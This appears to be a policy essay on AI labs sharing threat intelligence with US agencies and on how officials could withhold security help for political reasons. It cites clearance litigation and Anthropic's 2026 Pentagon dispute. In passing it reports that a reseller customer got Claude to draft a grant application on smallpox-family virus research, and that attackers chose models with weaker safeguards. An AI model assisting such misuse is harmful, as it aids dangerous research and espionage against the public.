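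Microsoft and Anthropic saw different parts of one Russian-linked espionage method. In July 2026 Microsoft reported that attackers were using hotel Wi-Fi to deliver malware, a technique it named CaptiveCrunch. In September Anthropic described the same technique from the attackers' side, which it could see because they had used Claude throughout the operation. Anthropic saw them compromise at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and target guests connected with Ukraine. An agency with both accounts could link the malware on a guest's laptop to the person who planned the attack.

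### Help as the price of information

Suppose, using invented figures, that the threat information a lab shares is worth $600 million a year to the government, and that sending useful intelligence back costs $20 million in analysts' time. The NSA would want that trade even if the lab had rejected every safety commitment. The lab would then be getting the briefings in exchange for information, and it could reasonably object if officials also called them a reward for good conduct.

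This makes a refusal to help less believable. In the earlier condition, the government's gain from keeping its word, *G*, had to exceed (*q* − *r*)*H*, the expected national loss from leaving a lab less protected. Let *V* be the yearly value of the lab's sightings and *w* the share it would hold back if the government refused to help. The condition becomes

*G* > (*q* − *r*)*H* + *wV*

In the earlier example, withholding only continuing services from a leading lab cost the country $1 billion a year. If the lab responded by holding back half of its $600 million worth of sightings, the cost would rise to $1.3 billion.

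The lab would be more likely to answer slowly, or to send short summaries instead of full records as before, than to hold back everything. It wants the authorities to pursue people who attack it, and it could lose public support if it kept quiet about a serious plot. It could also report the threats it sees to the FBI instead of the NSA, and the government as a whole would lose little.

Agencies and labs may also disagree about what to do with a suspicious account. A lab usually wants to ban it, but an agency may want to keep watching how the person uses it. When Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform serving virologists in May 2026, the operator returned within days. Anthropic had shared its findings with government authorities that month, about four months before publishing them. A ban can therefore keep an agency from monitoring an attacker without stopping the attacker for long.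 But a lab that leaves an account open may be helping with the next attack, so it would want a written request and a deadline.

When any lab reports an attacker, government analysts could tell it what they can about that attacker. The government could reserve red-team tests and vetting as rewards for labs that accept the commitments. This arrangement would also fit the restriction in the 2015 information-sharing law.

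### Why labs publish

A lab that publishes its findings has less to trade, since the attackers can read the report and the agency gets its contents without giving anything in return. But the lab can withhold the details an agency most wants. In its biology cases, Anthropic left out the names of the research institutions, their countries and the specific agents or techniques involved. It therefore got public credit for the discovery and still had valuable information to share privately.

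Publishing can also support lobbying. Anthropic argued in its February accusation that distillation "reinforces the rationale" for export controls that limit China's access to advanced chips. People who don't work for a lab can also bring labs' evidence to lawmakers. In April, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute cited OpenAI's letter and Google's threat report in testimony to the House committee on China.

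Anthropic's evidence only partly supports its conclusion about chips. As the company argues, copying a model's abilities at scale takes computing power, but it can take far less than developing them independently. Chip controls might therefore slow distillation less than they slow ordinary training. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, also points out that existing export controls don't cover unauthorized distillation. Identity checks and action against resellers would address such distillation more directly.

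OpenAI also had a stake in its June report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), which exposed Chinese accounts that blamed data centers for higher electricity bills. OpenAI needs data centers, and in a letter to congressional leaders it called computing power "a matter of national security". Yet OpenAI rated the campaign in the lowest category and found little or no engagement with most of the posts. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* summed up the result as "basically nothing". Publicizing such a weak campaign could make genuine local opposition look foreign, although OpenAI described the underlying debate as legitimate.

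Google has a simpler commercial reason. Its *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) summarizes the company's November findings and promotes its security product.

There are innocent explanations for all of this. Other labs, cloud companies and victims can use the reports to find the same attackers. Anthropic may support export controls because of what its investigators found. The company also publishes cases with no obvious bearing on chips, such as a network of fake dating apps, and some that embarrass it. In one of the embarrassing cases, a customer of an account reseller got Claude to draft, in about an hour, a complete grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. A history of being copied is also not an obvious selling point for a company preparing to list its shares.

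The lobbying motive seems real, given the export-control section and the letter timed for a hearing. But it explains which findings a lab emphasizes, and when, better than it explains whether they are true.

### Privacy and legal process

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally stops companies that carry or store messages for the public from volunteering their contents to the government. It has exceptions for emergencies and for protecting the company's own rights or property. How far the act applies to chatbot conversations isn't settled. Before sharing technical indicators under the 2015 information-sharing law, companies must remove personal information that they know isn't directly related to the threat. A careful lab will ask for a warrant or another legal order before sharing anything more.

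The forwarded Chinese requests contained names, email addresses and company data belonging to hundreds of people who had never chosen to use Claude. If a lab gave the NSA working passwords from such a request, it would be helping the agency spy as well as defend, and foreign customers might reasonably wonder what happened to their own data.

Some customers also pay for a service where the lab keeps no record of what they send. This protects hospitals and law firms. But the virologists' platform used such a service to hide its traffic from Anthropic, and its users kept reaching Claude this way after the bans.

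### How far to trust a lab's account

Labs choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its September cases were the most notable and novel it had found, not typical misuse. A broader check of 30 days of activity associated with adversarial states' institutions found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Even a large sample includes only the people a lab catches. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) describes an analysis of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity over a year. Of these, 67.3 percent had used AI to write malware or for similar purposes. The sample would not include skilled attackers who hid what they were doing. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told a Senate committee that leading American labs detect and prevent misuse "with mixed success".

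Attribution is harder still. In its June report, OpenAI couldn't establish which institution employed one group, even though the group's prompts used terms typical of Chinese public security work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes "gray zone" prompts that could be innocent or abusive. Resellers also obscure who is using a model. Anthropic found that some accounts in a pool used by Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so linking an account to one company doesn't show who sent each request.

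Outside evidence can help corroborate what a lab reports. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a case in which someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that outside researchers had linked to phishing messages. An agency should look for that kind of match in its own files before it acts on a lab's accusation. It should also record which findings originally came from the lab, or officials may mistake a repeated claim for a second source.

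### Large labs, small labs and open weights

Labs differ greatly in how much they can see and therefore in what they can ask for.

| Lab | What it can see | Bargaining position |
|---|---|---|
| Large lab with a public service | Many state-backed users, with account and payment records | Strong |
| Large lab that also sells security and cloud services | The above, plus attacks on its customers' networks | Very strong |
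| Small lab with a public service | Few such users, though perhaps some that others miss | Usually weak |
| Publisher of open weights | Almost nothing about people who run copies themselves | Weak |

No single lab sees all malicious use of AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation. If one large lab stops cooperating, a second can therefore replace only some of the information the first provided.

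A small lab's best sightings may come from people larger labs have turned away. The developer of the virologists' platform used a competitor's model for prompts that Claude would refuse. Zhipu gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model and switched to an older Claude model and another American lab's best model, because it judged their safeguards weaker. A lab with weak safeguards can therefore have more to offer an intelligence agency. If the NSA offered better security help in exchange for sightings, it could end up favoring labs that do less to prevent misuse.

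A lab that publishes its weights can still report break-ins, approaches to its staff and misuse of any service it runs itself, but it can't see what someone does with a downloaded copy. OpenAI says China's strategy for covert online operations emphasizes Chinese open-weight models that operators run on their own computers. If more state-backed users switch to such models, the large labs will also see less of what those users do, and the information the labs can offer will get them less help in return.

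## How to keep the help from becoming a political weapon

A lab with useful threat reports can bargain with the NSA, but it can't force anyone to brief it. Officials decide who gets a clearance and who hears a secret warning, and they can often keep their reasons classified. If the White House disliked a lab's chief executive, it could stop the briefings and call this a security decision. Rewarding safety commitments with government help would add to the danger, because officials would have another respectable-sounding reason to refuse it.

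### Why courts rarely step in

Thomas Egan lost his job as a laborer at a Navy submarine facility after the Navy denied him a security clearance. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), which still shapes disputes over clearances, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the board that hears federal employees' appeals couldn't review the Navy's reasons for the denial. Granting a clearance means predicting whether someone might betray secrets, and the justices thought agencies with security expertise should make that prediction.

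*Judicial Interpretations of Egan* (Fisher, 2009), a Law Library of Congress report, points out that the case concerned what Congress had intended for one review board, although government lawyers and other officials often cite it for broad and even unchecked presidential power. A much-cited passage from the opinion, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (2009), says that courts have been reluctant to interfere in national security affairs "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". Congress could therefore give labs a right of review.

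Briefings are even easier to withhold than clearances. To withdraw a clearance, an agency has to suspend or revoke it, which leaves a record, but it can stop briefing a lab just by not scheduling the next meeting.

### Suspended clearances at a security company

Trump fired Chris Krebs, the first director of CISA, in November 2020 after Krebs refused to endorse the false claim that Joe Biden had stolen the election. On 9 April 2025, in the White House's *Addressing Risks from Chris Krebs and Government Censorship*, Trump ordered agencies to revoke Krebs's clearance. He also told them to suspend clearances "held by individuals at entities associated with Krebs", pending a review of whether those clearances were in the national interest. The Record's *Trump orders probe of former CISA Director Chris Krebs over alleged censorship* (2025) reports that these entities included Krebs's employer,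 the security firm SentinelOne.

SentinelOne said that fewer than ten of its employees held clearances and that it would cooperate, according to Zero Day's *Trump Signs Memorandum Revoking Security Clearance of Former CISA Director Chris Krebs*. Krebs resigned from the company a week later. Reuters' *Cybersecurity industry falls silent as Trump turns ire on SentinelOne* (2025) found that other security companies mostly kept quiet. On the same day as the Krebs memorandum, the White House announced a similar order against Miles Taylor, a former official who had criticized Trump. That order also covered clearance holders at the University of Pennsylvania.

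An AI lab would be just as exposed. If it had five cleared employees, one memorandum could end all its classified briefings in an afternoon, even if nobody there had mishandled a secret.

### The orders against law firms

In 2025 Trump also signed orders against law firms associated with his political opponents. He sought to strip their lawyers of clearances, keep them out of federal buildings and cancel government contracts, according to States United's *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sued, and all four won in district court. By the time of the Susman ruling, every court that had considered such an order had found "grave constitutional violations" and permanently blocked it in full, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025).

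Nine other firms settled, offering a combined total of nearly $1 billion in free legal services, according to Best Law Firms' *Trump Administration Hopes to Revive Executive Orders Targeting Law Firms*. The threat therefore worked on more than two-thirds of these 13 firms, although the orders were probably illegal.

The government appealed. In March 2026 it told the appeals court that it would drop the case, then changed its mind within 24 hours (Bloomberg Government, *Trump DOJ Fights to Revive Big Law Orders After Reversal*). At the hearing in May, its lawyer argued that courts can't review a president's decision to revoke a clearance, even if the reason was race or religion (Foretek, 2026, *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*). He relied on *Lee v. Garland*, in which the same court declined in 2024 to review a clearance dispute. One lawyer who followed the hearing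 thought the clearance issue was among the government's best chances of a partial win (Bloomberg Government, *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders*). If courts accept the argument, a lab might have no legal remedy when a president suspends its clearances out of spite.

Another judge reviewed a clearance decision despite *Egan*. Trump had revoked the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, and in December 2025 Judge Amir Ali temporarily blocked the revocation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*, Ali reasoned that courts can't second-guess a prediction about someone's trustworthiness but can review whether the government gave that person a fair process. Ali also found that the motive was probably retaliation. The government appealed. PBS News' *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip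 security clearance from attorney* notes that agencies may still suspend Zaid's clearance for independent reasons.

These judges had unusually good evidence of Trump's motive because he had made it public. In the WilmerHale case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) quoted him saying that there were "a lot of law firms" he would be "going after". If an official quietly stopped briefing a lab, a court would have much less evidence of motive.

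### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over contract terms, when officials asked the company in fall 2025 to permit "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told officials that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that lawmakers hadn't anticipated how AI would change mass surveillance. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

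Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to give in. Otherwise he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, which would bar it from military work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
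| 24 February | Hegseth sets the deadline |
| 27 February | Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology; Hegseth announces the designation and tells military contractors to stop all business with the company |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic under two separate laws |
| 26 March | A California judge temporarily blocks one designation |
| 8 April | The federal appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend the other |
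| 12 June | The Commerce Department orders Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two new models |
| 1 July | The two models return |
| 27 August | The California court rules for Anthropic |
| 25 September | The Washington appeals court upholds the other designation |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, set out the government's reasons in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and that the model was a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also objected that the company had wanted a say in operational decisions and had become increasingly hostile in the press. An army has reason to worry about a supplier that might withdraw its product during a war.

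The California court rejected most of this. Anthropic had shown that it couldn't access or change a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. That left the claim that the government couldn't trust Anthropic, which rested largely on the company's public criticism. The judge ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process. She also pointed out that Michael had emailed Amodei about a possible contract the day after Hegseth signed the designation, writing, "I think we are very close here."

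The appeals court reached the opposite result on the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", because weighing the risks of new technology was part of his job. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. In April the same three judges had weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed the case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, as ongoing in November.

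Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. Before the second ruling, the government had argued that the designations were "distinct agency actions" (MLex, *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation*, 2026). A lab can therefore prove retaliation in one court and remain excluded because of another court's ruling.

The June order came from a different department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The company couldn't easily separate foreign users from Americans, so it took both models offline for everyone. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, reports that the stated grounds were controls on technologies essential to national security, along with a disagreement over a possible way around the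 models' safeguards. That is a more ordinary security reason than anger at a press interview. But the order came three days after Fable 5's release and during the Pentagon dispute, so other labs could easily see it as part of that dispute.

### What these cases show about leverage

None of these actions against Anthropic withdrew security help. Trump and Hegseth used their control over government purchasing, and Lutnick used export controls.

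The cases show that officials may respond to a disagreement with penalties much larger than the contract at stake. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years. The company told the appeals court that the designation could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in cancelled contracts. It still kept its two restrictions, so a threat to withhold briefings probably wouldn't change a large lab's position on something it cares about deeply. A small lab that depends on government work might behave more like the nine law firms.

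Suspending a lab's clearances would also hurt it more than the loss of briefings alone, because the same clearances let it do classified work. An official could suspend a clearance in a day, but getting one can take more than a year. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, nearly twice the nine and a half months that average processing times would suggest.

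The threat can be implicit. An agency that wants a favor, such as the pause in cryptography research that the NSA reportedly sought in 2026, could remind a lab how much it values their partnership. No public account suggests that the NSA did this, but a lab that relied on the agency's warnings might worry about refusing.

### Testing rules that few people can read

Officials can also favor some labs without punishing anyone, by keeping the rules secret. In early August 2026, leading AI companies agreed to a voluntary framework under which the government can review new models before release. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the administration didn't plan to publish it. Outsiders couldn't see which models it covered or which "trusted partners" would get early access to the most powerful ones. Someone familiar with the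 briefing said only a handful of companies attended, and that officials hadn't clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".

The framework appears to leave out models with openly published weights. Companies that make these models were unsure whether they could submit them, and some feared that customers would switch to "government-approved" closed models. Others thought the exclusion might help companies trying to catch up, since they would face fewer obstacles.

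The government can reasonably keep secret the exact hacking test that makes a model count as sensitive, because publishing it could show attackers which skills officials fear most. That reason doesn't apply to the rules on who is eligible, how to apply or how to appeal. RUSI contrasts the American approach with the European Union's, in which a published law sets out the AI Office's powers to request information and evaluate models.

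The framework covers testing rather than security help, but the NSA is central to both. If the NSA kept the partnership rules secret too, a small lab that was turned away couldn't tell whether it had failed a requirement, was waiting in a long queue or had offended someone.

### Which safeguards would have helped

The government could publish the grounds on which it may refuse or suspend help, such as a leak, a failed audit or a broken safety commitment. If such a list had been binding, Trump couldn't have suspended clearances at SentinelOne over one employee's views on an election. But published criteria didn't protect Anthropic. One of the relevant laws defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a system, yet Hegseth applied the term to an American company that wanted different contract terms. The safety commitments also need clear wording, because an official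 can accuse almost any lab of breaking a promise to "develop AI responsibly". A promise to finish an outside test before release is much easier to check.

Requiring a separate written reason for each person would have made it hard for officials to suspend the clearances of a whole law firm. The suspensions covered all of a firm's employees, whatever their jobs and whatever they used their clearances for, according to The Steady State's *Judicial Constraint of President’s Security Clearance Authority Affirmed*. But written reasons wouldn't have stopped the ban on Anthropic, because Trump and Hegseth announced it three days before Michael finished his memo. The memo also didn't address whether a milder measure would work, although Congress requires the Secretary to decide that first. The lab should therefore receive the reasons before a suspension takes effect, as in the three-tier scheme.

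A federal judge could independently review the government's reasons for acting against a lab by reading the classified evidence in private. Justice Byron White, dissenting in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, argued that a hearing could examine the reasons for a dismissal and still protect secrets. Such a review would have stopped the action against Zaid, which Judge Ali did block. The June export order lasted 19 days, so review would probably have done little about it. After Anthropic sued over its designation, the California court took 17 days to issue even a temporary ruling.

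Judges are a better choice than an inspector general, whom a president can remove. Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in his first week back in office. A new review board would be vulnerable too, because the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that presidents may fire members of independent agencies at will (Law360, *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits*). However, an inspector general can search an agency's files for a pattern that no single lab could see, and judges often defer to the government on security. Judges also normally presume that officials acted properly, though *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (5th edition)* (Goodman, Watt and Morganstein-Foley, 2026) documents cases in which the administration's conduct has led courts to stop presuming this.

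**Reports to Congress.** Every six months, agencies could tell the intelligence committees how many tests, briefings and vetting decisions each lab received and how long it waited. Committee staff could then see if one lab always came last. If agencies had also been required to report the testing framework's criteria, officials couldn't have hidden them from Congress, even if the public never saw them. Reports wouldn't have stopped Hegseth's designation of Anthropic. He wrote to the committees when he made it, and his letters didn't describe any milder measures he had considered.

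**Congress could make the help a legal right.** For example, it could entitle every lab that meets the conditions to a yearly red-team test, and let a lab sue if the agency refuses. The 2018 supply-chain law already gives an excluded company 60 days to go to court (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Legal limits helped Anthropic against Hegseth's order that contractors stop all business with it, because the California court found that no law gave him that power, but they didn't help against the designation that the appeals court upheld. A legal right to unclassified services would be safer than a right to clearances, because the government claims that the Constitution puts clearances under the President's control.

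Having more than one agency provide the help would protect a lab from a grudge within one department. A lab that the NSA turned away could still ask the Department of Homeland Security. The NSA kept using Anthropic's Mythos model while the Pentagon was blacklisting the company. But several providers can't protect a lab from the President. After Trump's February order, Homeland Security's leaders told staff to block Anthropic's tools, and the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs also cut the company off. Both agencies should apply the same published conditions, or the second would weaken the incentive to meet the first's.

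### A test that never gets scheduled

Suppose a lab has met every condition for a yearly red-team test, which the law requires by 30 September. In March its chief executive criticizes the President on television. The NSA then postpones the test three times without explanation. Nobody has revoked a clearance or sent a letter that the lab could challenge.

With the safeguards in place, the agency would have to explain the missed deadline within two weeks. Suppose it blames a staff shortage, but the next report to Congress shows that the other five labs got their tests on time and that one team spent six weeks without an assignment. The lab takes this to a judge, who reads the team's classified schedule and orders a test by the end of January. In the meantime, the lab still gets emergency warnings because all labs receive them.

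The lab has waited four extra months, but it gets its test. It would have more trouble proving that NSA analysts had started sharing less in meetings, because the reports would show only that the meetings took place.
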